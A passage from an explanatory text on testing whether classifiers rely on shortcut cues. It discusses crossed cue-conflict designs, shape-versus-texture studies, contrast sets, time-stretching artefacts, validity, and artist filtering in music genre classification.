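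Such a test has a crossed design, in which every value of one cue occurs with every value of the other. The smallest crossed design has two values of each cue. Suppose an experimenter takes cha chas at 124 BPM and jives at 172 BPM, and makes a second version of each recording at the other dance's tempo. The experimenter then counts how often a system answers "Jive" in each of the four conditions.

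Let *C* and *J* stand for the cha cha and jive patterns, and let *y*(*J*, 124) be the percentage of "Jive" answers for the jive pattern at 124 BPM. The effect of tempo is the average change in *y* when the tempo rises and the pattern stays the same:

½ {[*y*(*C*, 172) − *y*(*C*, 124)] + [*y*(*J*, 172) − *y*(*J*, 124)]}.

The effect of pattern is the average change when the pattern switches from cha cha to jive and the tempo stays the same:

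½ {[*y*(*J*, 124) − *y*(*C*, 124)] + [*y*(*J*, 172) − *y*(*C*, 172)]}.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one cue depends on the other:

[*y*(*J*, 172) − *y*(*J*, 124)] − [*y*(*C*, 172) − *y*(*C*, 124)].

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary systems. All the percentages are invented.

| | Relies on tempo | Recognises patterns at their usual speed only | Recognises patterns at any speed |
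|---|---|---|---|
| Cha cha pattern, 124 BPM | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Cha cha pattern, 172 BPM | 84% | 14% | 4% |
| Jive pattern, 124 BPM | 12% | 14% | 96% |
| Jive pattern, 172 BPM | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Effect of tempo (points) | 82 | 46 | 0 |
| Effect of pattern (points) | 10 | 46 | 92 |
| Interaction (points) | 4 | 72 | 0 |

The fixed-speed system has a large interaction because it detects Jive only when the pattern and the tempo are both right. Otherwise it picks one of seven labels at random, which gives "Jive" about 14% of the time.

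An ordinary test set contains only the cha chas at 124 BPM and the jives at 172, and the three systems perform identically on it. Slowing down the jives exposes the two faulty systems but barely distinguishes them, since they label 12% and 14% of the recordings as jives. Speeding up the cha chas does distinguish them, since one labels 84% of the recordings as jives and the other 14%. Both would get most of these recordings wrong, so the experimenter has to record which label each system gives, not just whether it is correct.

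Detecting a small interaction takes many recordings. With 100 separate recordings in each condition, the 4-point interaction in the first column has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance, unlike the 72-point interaction in the second column.

Each condition also needs the same number of recordings, or at least its own average. Suppose that 95% of the fast recordings are jives and 95% of the slow ones are cha chas, as might happen in an unaltered collection. The system that recognises patterns at any speed would then answer "Jive" for 91.4% of the fast recordings and 8.6% of the slow ones. Comparing only these two figures would suggest a tempo effect of 83 percentage points, even though the system ignores tempo.

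### Shape against texture in images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known test with conflicting cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier, recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

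Removing the texture was inconclusive. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but these look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore used style-transfer software, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four networks labeled correctly.

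People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For a widely used network called ResNet-50, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The preference depends at least partly on the training data. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, the figure rose to 81%.

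*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what these images show. The pictures that supplied the texture also supplied colour and fragments of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The paper also distinguishes preference from reliance. A network may follow texture when the cues conflict because it is conspicuous, yet depend more on shape in ordinary photographs.

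They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting photographs into a grid of nine squares and shuffling them, and local shape, such as the outline of an ear, by using 36 squares instead. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test.

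| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with newer training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but comparing rows assumes the alterations were equally strong, and they were not. In a separate check with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by the researchers' own measure, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more from the shuffling. Comparisons within a row are safer, and they show that the standard ResNet-50 depended on local shape much more than people did.

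The two studies also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The classifier in the invented example of rumbas and jives would always go by tempo in a test with conflicting cues. Yet if an experimenter withheld the tempo, it would keep 84% of its accuracy (80% instead of 95%) by using rhythm. Similarly, ResNet-50 can go by texture in 78% of conflicts and still keep 80% of its accuracy when the texture is weaker.

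*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further problems with the images and the scoring. Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 of the 7,680 combinations of shape and texture that their source pictures allowed, and some pictures appeared more often than others. Many of the combinations are also hard to recognise. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so a percentage that counts only these answers leaves out about three-quarters of the images.

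Such a percentage also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape preference, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Effects calculated over all the test items, as in the table of imaginary systems, would distinguish the two.

Kim and colleagues made 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right label among all the categories. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older ones. However, the researchers picked categories that people can recognise easily from one of the cues, such as clocks by shape and strawberries by texture, and a different selection might shift the balance. Images that isolate a cue also can't show which cue a network follows when the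 two disagree.

### Small edits that change the right answer

A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants so. With text, an editor can often change a few words so that the correct label changes while most other cues remain. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call a group of such edits to one test item a "contrast set". One example starts with a negative review of a film that has a promising premise and plenty of gags but never connects with its audience. The edited review has the same subject and much of the same wording, but the film now succeeds.

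Specialists, usually the dataset's creators, wrote edits for ten datasets. They did not look at any model's answers while writing, because that could have tailored the edits to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. The table gives results for five of the models tested, all among the best of their time.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
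|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Which event came first? (MATRES) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP, with partial credit) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last column is the strictest, because a model gets credit only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. If there are two possible labels and an edit changes which one is correct, a model that ignores the edit will be right on exactly one version. Its average accuracy will be 50%, but its score in the last column will be 0%.

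The grammar task in the last row comes close to this. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The program got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases, so it usually attached both phrases to the same word. The same kind of program scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, where such difficult phrases are a small part of the total.

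A model might score lower on edited items because they are harder or less natural. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four of the datasets themselves, and nobody answered an item they had edited. On the film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may account for part of the model's drop there.

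Another check is to make equally small edits that leave the answer unchanged. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) did this with logic problems in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They translated each problem into formal logic, changed one operator, such as "or" to "and", and used a solver to determine whether the answer had changed. A language model then rewrote the sentence to match. On FOLIO, a set of problems about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the accuracy of the language model Gemma3-27B rose 3.6 points when the edit preserved the answer and fell 23.3 points when the edit changed it. All seven models did worse with the edits that changed the answer, so the editing alone does not explain the drop. The results were less regular on a second set, puzzles about the order of objects.

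One explanation is that the models had learned to associate the familiar problems with their original answers. Gemma3-27B still gave the original answer to 27.5% of the FOLIO problems whose answer had changed. But because there are few possible answers, some errors will match the original by chance. Qwen3-4B lost almost as much accuracy but gave the original answer only 15.9% of the time. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that it had difficulty reasoning about the altered problems. The models they tested are small, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

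Comparing only average accuracy can also hide an edit's effect, because answers that switch from wrong to right offset those that switch from right to wrong. After one edit that preserved the correct answer, Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO rose only from 81.2% to 82.1%, but its answers to 16% of the edited problems switched between right and wrong.

Some datasets already contain items in which a cue and the label disagree. In MultiNLI, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs, but many pairs with "never" are not contradictions. Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at such exceptions for each suspected cue. A classifier that relies on "never" should answer "contradiction" for these exceptions more often than for pairs without the word. They used this comparison only to choose which cues to investigate, because the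 exceptions may also differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to the cue. Their edits then removed the cue and kept the label, which is the reverse of what a contrast set does.

An experimenter can also write items in which the cues point to the wrong answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) did this for TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Each of its 790 questions comes with a true and a false answer, and the true ones more often contain negations such as "no" or "not". A program that used six features of an answer's wording, including negation, hedging and length, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. The researchers then had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer, hedged and negative, and the true one was a bare statement. The program chose the false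 answer in all 131 pairs.

They also trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using the internal representations of a different language model. On the reversed pairs, five scored below 50%, the score for guessing. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%. It chose the false answer in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, so it must have been using a cue that pointed the wrong way. To test whether that cue was the wording, the researchers retrained the classifier on 476 of the original pairs, chosen so that the six features barely predicted the answer. Its score on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0%, compared with an average of 24.2% after training on random sets of 476 pairs.

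A good score on reversed items is harder to interpret. The classifier based on another model, ModernBERT, was right on 61.8% of the reversed pairs, but on only 53.4% of a second set of 131 pairs with natural wording. It evidently did not depend on the six features in the same way, but the second score is close to chance, so it had not learned to recognise true statements in general either. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can show that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but can't confirm that it draws the line correctly, because nobody can write every variation of an item.

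## Check that the alteration changed only what it should

An alteration can make a classifier mislabel a recording by changing something other than the cue being tested. Suppose software shortens a recording of a cha cha by 5%, which raises its tempo, and a classifier then labels it a tango. The classifier may depend on tempo. But the software may also have blurred the drumbeats, and a classifier that recognises rhythm well in clean recordings might fail on blurred ones.

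An error on an altered recording is evidence of a shortcut only if the original label is still correct and the processing has not damaged the sound. The change should also be no larger than the differences between real recordings, and the result should not be so strange that any system would fail. The alteration should change only the cue, and nothing else that could affect the label.

### The right label must survive

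Listeners can check whether the label still fits an altered recording. Sturm and Flexer describe earlier experiments in which Sturm filtered recordings to change how a system labelled their genre. The filtering was audible, but listening tests confirmed that people still heard the same genre. Such filters could lower the system's accuracy to chance or raise it to 100%.

Listeners' answers need a baseline too, because someone who mislabels an altered rumba might have mislabelled the original. Sturm and Flexer cite an experiment in which people sorted songs into 19 genres with between 26% and 71% accuracy. The experimenter should compare each listener's answers before and after the alteration. Playing some unaltered recordings twice also helps, because people sometimes label the same recording differently. If listeners change their answers for 12% of the altered recordings and 11% of the repeated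 originals, the alteration has probably made little difference to what they hear.

### Artefacts of time-stretching

*A Time-Scale Modification Dataset with Subjective Quality Labels* (Roberts and Paliwal, 2020) describes the artefacts, or faults added by processing, that time-stretching commonly causes. Many programs use a phase vocoder, which measures the frequencies in short overlapping frames of sound and then respaces the frames. Longer frames give more precise frequencies but less precise timing, so they smear sharp attacks such as drum hits. The phase vocoder's output can also sound hazy or reverberant. Other programs cut up the waveform and overlap the pieces. These programs can skip an attack when they speed music up, or repeat one when they slow it down. A skipped or repeated drum hit is especially serious in a test of rhythm, because it changes the pattern the experimenter wants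 to preserve.

Roberts and Paliwal collected 42,529 quality ratings of time-stretched music, speech and other sounds. Ratings rose as the playback speed approached the original. Slowing a sound down generally lowered its rating more than speeding it up by the same ratio, and music with more sharp attacks got lower ratings. Dance music has many sharp attacks, and Sturm and Flexer's classifiers depend on them because the classifiers' features mostly mark where notes begin.

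The ratings provide little evidence about changes of 5%, because the main part of the dataset has no speeds between 0.83 and 1.38 times the original except 0.9961. One program did badly at that speed, though it was among the best at all others, because an error in its code had introduced breaks into the spectrum of some files at speeds between 0.9 and 1.1. Even a small change in speed can therefore add unwanted changes to the sound, so the experimenter has to check the software at the settings the experiment uses.

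A simple control is to stretch each recording and then restore it. Stretching by a factor of 1.05 and then by 1/1.05, or about 0.952, returns the music to its original tempo but processes it twice. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of the originals and 60% of the stretched recordings. If it is right on 91% of the restored recordings, processing artefacts probably explain little of the drop in accuracy. If it is right on only 60% of them, artefacts could explain the whole drop. The experimenter should also save the stretched and restored recordings in the same file format, since Sturm and Flexer cite evidence that audio encoding can affect classification.

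Stretching the training recordings as well could make the classifier less sensitive to the artefacts, but if every recording gets the same stretch, rumbas are still slower than jives and tempo still predicts the label. Rodríguez-Algarra (2020), in *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline*, warns that applying the same fixed alteration to both the training and test sets may leave the correlation intact, and recommends altering only one of them. An experimenter could instead train on recordings that software has stretched and then restored to their original tempo, and test on stretched ones.

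Sturm stretched the ballroom recordings with a program called Rubber Band and listened to several of the results to check their quality. He does not report a stretch-and-restore control, but his pitch test comes close to one. To raise the pitch by 5%, software of this type usually makes the recording 5% longer without changing the pitch, then speeds up playback until the recording has its original length. The result has the original tempo but keeps many of the artefacts of stretching. Pitch changes of up to 16% had little effect on the neural network DeSPerF-BALLROOM, so smearing and haziness are unlikely to explain its errors after stretches of 5% or 6%.

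### How large and how strange a change can be

A classifier's failure on music that nobody would play at the altered speed matters little in practice. The competition rules allow each dance's tempo to differ only slightly from the middle of its range, by about 2% for the Viennese waltz and up to 4% for the rumba. A 5% change would therefore put a recording from the middle of any dance's range outside the rules.

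The Ballroom collection itself is more varied. Its cha chas range from 92 to 137 BPM, so one at 124 BPM stays within that range after a 5% change in length, which takes it to 118 or 131 BPM. A 15% change is harder to defend because it takes a typical quickstep from 204 BPM to 177 or 240, and all the collection's quicksteps are between 189 and 216. Failures at 5% are therefore more informative about ordinary music than failures at 15%, although a teacher who slows music down for beginners may care about both.

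Even a modest change can produce an input that no system trained on ordinary recordings could handle. People do well on the altered recordings, so the information is still there, but that doesn't mean a classifier should be able to find it. For example, people recognise silhouettes much better than image networks do.

A reference system that does not use the suspect cue gives a better comparison. Dixon and colleagues' classifier would work, because its description of each bar does not depend on tempo. If its labels stayed the same after stretching, the recordings would still contain usable rhythmic information. The reference system only needs accuracy that is above chance and does not fall. The experimenter can also try an equally strange alteration that leaves the cue unchanged, as Sturm did by changing the pitch.

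### What else changes with the tempo

Roberts and Paliwal argue that an ideally stretched recording would be indistinguishable from one of a musician playing at another speed. Almost all stretching programs make each struck piano note die away more slowly, which does not happen when a pianist plays more slowly. The table uses illustrative values to compare a band that plays more slowly with software that makes a recording 5% longer.

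| | Original | Band plays more slowly | Software stretches the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between beats | 500 ms | 525 ms | 525 ms |
| Attack of a note | 20 ms | about 20 ms | 21 ms, or longer if smeared |
| Vibrato (wavering of the pitch) | 6 per second | about 6 per second | 5.7 per second |
| Reverberation of the room | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | about 1.6 s |

Restoring the recording reverses these changes, so the stretch-and-restore control cannot show whether they affect a classifier. The pitch test has the same limitation, because faster playback shortens the attacks and reverberation again. A better check is to generate music from a score at two tempos, keeping the instruments' attacks, vibrato and reverberation the same. The experimenter could also record a band at both tempos, although musicians may phrase differently when they slow down.

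Some programs protect attacks by varying the amount of stretching over time. According to Rubber Band Library's *Technical notes*, Rubber Band resets its phase vocoder at percussive attacks and adapts the stretch ratio between them. The library's documentation likens the ratio the user sets to a long-term average. If the varying ratio moved some notes relative to others, it would slightly change the rhythm. To check, the experimenter can mark where the notes begin in both versions and divide the times in the stretched version by the stretch factor. The results should match the times in the original.

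The length of the excerpt changes too. DeSPerF-BALLROOM takes its majority vote over 21 segments of a 30-second excerpt, but over 22 after a 5% stretch and 19 after a 5% shortening. Each segment also contains a little less of the music after stretching and a little more after shortening. The experimenter can take the same number of segments from each version to keep the vote comparable.

### Could these side effects explain the failures at about 5%?

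Most of the changes in the table are too small to matter for DeSPerF-BALLROOM. Each set of 13 numbers summarises 100 milliseconds of sound, so lengthening an attack by a millisecond should make almost no difference. Vibrato usually moves the pitch by far less than 11 semitones, the smallest change the features can resolve. The design does not rule out an effect of longer reverberation, which could weaken the contrast between one note and the next. But it is hard to see why slightly more or less reverberation would correct 16 errors as the tempos moved towards the usual ones for each dance.

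The system's fixed window is a more serious alternative explanation for one dance, the cha cha. The system's features compare the music with copies delayed by up to 4 seconds. Two bars of a cha cha at 124 BPM last 3.87 seconds, which fits, but after a 5% stretch they last 4.06 seconds, so the curve loses its peak for a repeat after two bars. It keeps the peak for a repeat after one bar, but a system that needed both peaks could fail on slower cha chas without using tempo as a shortcut.

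This cannot be the main explanation for Sturm's results. The cha chas that he altered until the system mislabelled them became faster on average, so their two-bar patterns fitted into the window more easily. The window also had room for two bars of the jives that the system labelled as tangos at about 130 BPM, since two bars last 3.69 seconds at that tempo.

Sturm and Flexer's seven classifiers use delays from 0.23 to 4.14 seconds. Two bars of the same cha cha still fall within this range after a 5% stretch, but a 15% stretch lengthens them to 4.45 seconds. The quavers are 0.242 seconds apart, and shortening the music by 5% brings this to the lower limit. The limited range of delays might therefore contribute to the losses, particularly at 15%.

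An experimenter could test the effect of the window without stretching the audio. In DeSPerF-BALLROOM, the last 40 of the 800 inputs cover the longest 5% of the delays. Setting those inputs to 0.5, roughly the value for sound that does not repeat, would remove this information without changing the tempo. If the classifier still gave the same labels, losing these delays alone probably did not cause the errors.

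A failure caused by the window would still be a real fault in the system, because a band playing more slowly would trigger it too. Smearing exists only in the processed recording, so a failure it caused would make the experiment unreliable as a test of how the system handles slow music.

### Why adversarial perturbations say less about the cue

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change that an algorithm makes to an input to cause a classification error. The algorithm often uses the classifier's internal numbers to find the direction in which the error grows fastest. A cue-specific alteration instead changes a property the experimenter chose beforehand, such as tempo.

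A linear classifier shows how tiny changes can add up. DeSPerF-BALLROOM receives ten seconds of sound as 220,500 numbers. Suppose that an imaginary classifier multiplies each of these by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get the log-odds of the right label. An attacker who changes every number by 0.01, always in the harmful direction, lowers the log-odds by

220,500 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 2.2.

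This is enough to reduce the probability of the right label from 75% to 25%. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical shift would be √220,500 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.005, which is 470 times smaller.

Each of the 220,500 changes contributes equally to the error, so the error may not be due to a property such as tempo or instrumentation. The result shows that a small change in one particular direction takes the recording across the boundary between two labels, but that could be true of a classifier that relies mainly on rhythm as well as one that relies on tempo. Methods for explaining a classifier's decisions may not reveal which cue it relies on, since Sturm and Flexer report that many popular ones work poorly on deliberately altered inputs.

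They also describe an attack on classifiers of musical instruments. The researchers changed the waveforms in ways that were almost imperceptible, except for some high-frequency sounds. Accuracy fell close to random guessing, and the researchers could make the system name any instrument they wanted. This casts doubt on the idea that the system recognizes instruments as people do, but it doesn't reveal which cues the system uses in ordinary recordings. Similar attacks can be a security problem, and the same researchers used one to artificially raise the play counts of songs in a real music recommender.

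Altering a single cue is much more informative than an attack that can produce any label, because it tests a prediction that could turn out wrong. Changing the tempo should have little effect on a system that ignores tempo, but it should shift the labels of a system that relies on tempo to dances near the new speed. Sturm's prediction that any recording would be labeled "Tango" at 130 BPM held for cha chas and jives but not for every dance, which suggests that something besides tempo also affects the labels.

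Sturm's deflation test combines the two approaches. He searched for errors as an attacker would, but he could vary only the tempo, so the errors are still evidence that the classifier relies on tempo or something that changes with it.

### Four kinds of validity

Even a fair alteration supports only certain conclusions. Sturm and Flexer classify these conclusions using a scheme from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which defines validity as the truth of a conclusion drawn from evidence. Its four kinds of validity concern whether two things vary together, whether one causes the other, whether a measurement reflects the intended concept, and whether a finding holds elsewhere.

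Statistical conclusion validity is about whether two things really vary together. Random labels had a mean recall of about 12.5% on Ballroom, with a standard deviation of 2 points, while all seven classifiers exceeded 60%, so chance is not a credible explanation for their performance. The differences among the classifiers are much less certain. Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data, and the better of the two classifiers that fit bell-shaped distributions beat the best of the five that look up similar recordings in only about 60% of them.

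The effect of stretching needs a statistical test as well. Suppose the classifier labels 210 recordings before and after they are stretched, and stretching turns 20 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points. If each switch were equally likely to go in either direction, we would expect 12.5 of the 25 to go from right to wrong, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The actual 20 is three standard deviations higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

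An experiment has internal validity if it can show what caused its result. Sturm and Flexer give the example of a trial in which young patients receive one medicine and elderly patients another, so the effect of the medicine can't be separated from that of age. The ordinary Ballroom test can't separate the effects of tempo and rhythm either, so it shows only that the classifiers learned something about the collection that predicts its labels. Stretching the recordings can show that a change in tempo caused errors, provided that artefacts and other side effects did not, but it can't show that tempo was the only cause of the original score.

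A measurement has construct validity if it reflects the concept it is meant to measure. A doctor can measure blood pressure with a cuff instead of inserting a device into a vein because physics connects the two measurements. No comparable theory connects the number of correct Ballroom labels to the recognition of rhythm, and a system that recognized rhythm perfectly might not get a perfect score. If the two kinds of waltz had identical rhythmic patterns, a system that ignored tempo and instruments could label all 175 waltzes "Waltz" and everything else correctly. It would mislabel the 65 Viennese waltzes and score 90.7%, less than the 96% that Dixon and colleagues reached with tempo and other features.

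Stretching makes the test more relevant to rhythm, since a system that recognises patterns at any speed should keep its score. But an unchanged score would not prove that the system recognises rhythm, because one that identified the dances by their instruments would also give the same labels at every tempo.

External validity is whether a conclusion holds for other recordings, systems or settings. The seven classifiers also succeeded on newer recordings from the same website, which shows that what they had learned was not specific to the original 698. When Sturm and Flexer retrained them on part of the newer collection and tested them on the rest, the five classifiers that look up similar recordings scored 3 to 6 points higher than they had on the original collection. Neither result shows that the classifiers recognised rhythm, because tempo may be linked to the labels in the same way in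 both collections.

Rodríguez-Algarra arranges the four kinds in a hierarchy, in which a conclusion at one level depends on those below it. He compares repeated experiments to arrows shot at a target. More arrows make the average more certain, but they do not move it to the centre if the archer aims at the wrong place. If the newer recordings contain the same link between tempo and label, testing on thousands more of them would only measure the same unintended ability more precisely.

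## Change the train and test split, and combine interventions

An experimenter can change a recording's tempo, but can't change only its performer. To control for the performer, the experimenter has to choose which recordings go into the training set and which go into the test set.

Suppose a classifier learns from nine Bob Marley songs with the label "reggae". It can label a tenth Marley song correctly by recognising his voice, or perhaps the way the songs were produced, without having learned what reggae is. Scores tend to rise when the training and test sets contain songs from the same album, which researchers call the album effect. *Artist filtering for non-western music classification* attributes this effect to production conditions such as recording quality and mixing. The artist effect is a similar rise when the two sets contain songs by the same artists.

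Rodríguez-Algarra points out that someone who only wants to attach genre labels to a fixed set of recordings may benefit from a system that recognises artists. But most researchers use a collection to find out whether a system can also recognise genres in other music, which may be by artists who are not in the collection.

### Artist filtering

The usual remedy is an artist filter, which puts all of an artist's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer introduced it in *Improvements of Audio-Based Music Similarity and Genre Classification* (2005). They tested a program that gave each track the genre of the most similar-sounding track. On 729 tracks in six genres, the filter lowered accuracy from 79% to 64%. Always guessing "classical" would have been right 44% of the time, so the program lost 15 of its 35 percentage points above that baseline.

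On a second collection, with 22 genres, accuracy fell from 71% to 27%. That collection had 2,522 tracks by only 103 artists, or about 24 each. Without the filter, the classifier could therefore match a typical track to many others by the same artist, all with the same genre label.

A filter can also change which method looks best. In *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification*, Flexer (2007) compared three methods on the smaller collection. Two described timbre, one using a statistical model for each song and the other using one for each genre. The third described how loudness fluctuates over time.

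| Method | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Closest song was by the same artist (no filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre, one model per song | 75.7% | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| Timbre, one model per genre | 69.0% | 61.2% | Not applicable |
| Loudness fluctuations, per song | 63.1% | 55.6% | 24.7% |

The first method was significantly better than either of the others without the filter, but neither difference was significant with it. A likely reason, shown in the last column, is that the first method matched almost half of the test songs to another song by the same artist. A researcher who chose a method using the ordinary split might have picked the one that was best at identifying artists.

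### Why the filtered score is hard to interpret

An artist filter gives a better estimate of how well a system will do on new artists. It is less useful for measuring how much a system gained from familiar artists, because it changes both the training data and the test data.

Suppose a collection has 100 blues recordings, 20 by each of five musicians. A random split puts all five musicians in both the training and test sets. A filtered split might put four in the training set and the fifth in the test set. If the score falls, the classifier may have relied on recognising musicians. But it has also learned about blues from four musicians instead of five, and the fifth may play in an unusual style that would be hard to label anyway. The two scores come from different trained classifiers and different test recordings, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

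The example is close to the real case of GTZAN, the most widely used public collection for genre recognition, which Tzanetakis and Cook published in 2002. It has 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds, 100 for each of ten genres. In the blues class, all but one of the artists appear in more than ten excerpts, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley.

With so few artists, an experimenter can't make many different filtered splits. Flexer's collection had the same problem, with only five jazz and blues artists. When he divided it into ten parts and tested on each in turn, some parts had no jazz or blues. The standard deviation of accuracy across the parts was about 3 points without the filter and about 10 with it.

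### The regulated bootstrap: one trained system, two tests

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, avoid the change in training data by giving the same trained system both an ordinary test and one with only unseen artists. The difficulty is to make sure that enough recordings by unseen artists are left over. Their solution, the regulated bootstrap, works as follows on GTZAN:

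1. For each genre, draw 100 times at random from its 100 recordings, putting each recording back after it is drawn. Some recordings come up more than once, and about 63 different ones come up at least once. These go into training, and the recordings that never came up go into the test.
2. Count the test recordings whose artist does not appear in training. If there are at least ten, keep this draw.
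3. If there are fewer than ten, pick artists at random and set aside all their recordings, until at least ten recordings are set aside. Draw 100 times from the remaining recordings only, put everything that did not come up into the test, and return to step 2.
4. Combine the ten genres and train a system on the result.
5. Score the system on the whole test, then on a pruned version without the artists who appear in training.

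For example, suppose a genre has 12 recordings, five by Ann, four by Bob and three by Cat, and the test must include at least three by unseen artists. If the first 12 draws miss two of Ann's recordings, one of Bob's and one of Cat's, all three artists are in training, so the pruned test would be empty. The procedure then picks an artist, say Cat, and draws 12 times from the nine recordings by Ann and Bob. If these draws miss one recording by each of them, the ordinary test contains those two and Cat's three, while the pruned test contains only Cat's three.

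Both scores now come from the same trained system, so a difference between them can't be due to training. Cat's music may still be harder to label than Ann's or Bob's, so the experimenter repeats the whole procedure with new draws that leave out different artists. In simulations, blues needed step 3 in 99.99% of draws, while disco, which has the most artists, needed it in 0.11%.

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues made 40 such draws. For each one, they trained systems with every combination of 12 sets of audio features and eight learning algorithms, or 40 × 12 × 8 = 3,840 systems in all. They did not tune the systems, because they wanted a wide range of scores, including poor ones. A straight line described the relation between the two mean recalls well:

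pruned score = 0.712 × ordinary score + 0.034.

A system with an ordinary score of 0.80 would thus get about 0.60 on unseen artists, and one with 0.50 would get about 0.39. A system that guesses among the ten genres should get 0.10 on both tests, and the line gives 0.105. So the systems typically lost a little under 30% of their above-chance score.

The pruned test is smaller than the ordinary one, but size does not explain the lower scores. Scores on the pruned test equalled or exceeded those on the ordinary test in only 12.8% of comparisons. When the researchers instead cut the ordinary test to the same size by removing recordings at random, the figure was 53.7%.

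The loss varied widely between genres. Recall for blues fell by 19 percentage points, more than half its original value. Recall for disco fell by less than 10% of its original value, as one might expect from its variety of artists. But metal and classical lost even less, although each has fewer than half as many artists as disco. Systems also recognised these two genres best, so they may differ enough from the other genres that knowing the artist helps little.

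Recognising artists may not explain all of the loss. Songs by one artist also resemble each other in ways that belong to the genre, such as rhythm or instrumentation, and a system that had learned only those properties might still do worse on new artists. The 0.712 therefore measures the effect of testing on new artists, which may be larger than the effect of the shortcut.

Every system learns from an ordinary draw of recordings, so the experiment also can't show whether different training recordings would have produced a system that relied less on artists. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the test fixed and vary the training data.

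### Splits in current research

Some recent work extends the original filter. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification* (2026) trains a classifier to predict when a pop song entered the charts. Because a duet belongs to two artists, the paper links all artists who share a song and keeps each linked group on one side of the split. *Gangqinpu* (2026), a collection of piano music, applies the same idea to compositions, keeping all performances of a score together with possibly related arrangements and excerpts.

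Other researchers still test on GTZAN without separating the artists. In *ResMamba*, Zhang and Qu (2026) reported 88.99% accuracy on it for a new neural network. They split the tracks at random within each genre to match earlier studies. They say the training and test sets share no audio because each track stays whole, but GTZAN contains repeated recordings and they excluded only one unreadable file, so copies of the same recording could have ended up in both sets.

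The same network scored 65.75% on FMA-Medium, a larger collection with an official split that separates artists. FMA-Medium has 16 genres and different music, so the difference between the two scores is not an estimate of the artist effect. Putting 88.99% into the formula above would also be unreliable, because the 2019 systems with the highest scores did not fit the line well and the size of the loss depended on the features. The loss was about 16 points for two of the feature sets but only 4 for another.

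### A cue that nobody can hear

GTZAN has confounders besides artists. Some of the highest-scoring systems on the collection used scattering features, which describe how the strength of the sound in each of 85 frequency bands changes over time. Deeper versions also describe how fast each band's strength fluctuates.

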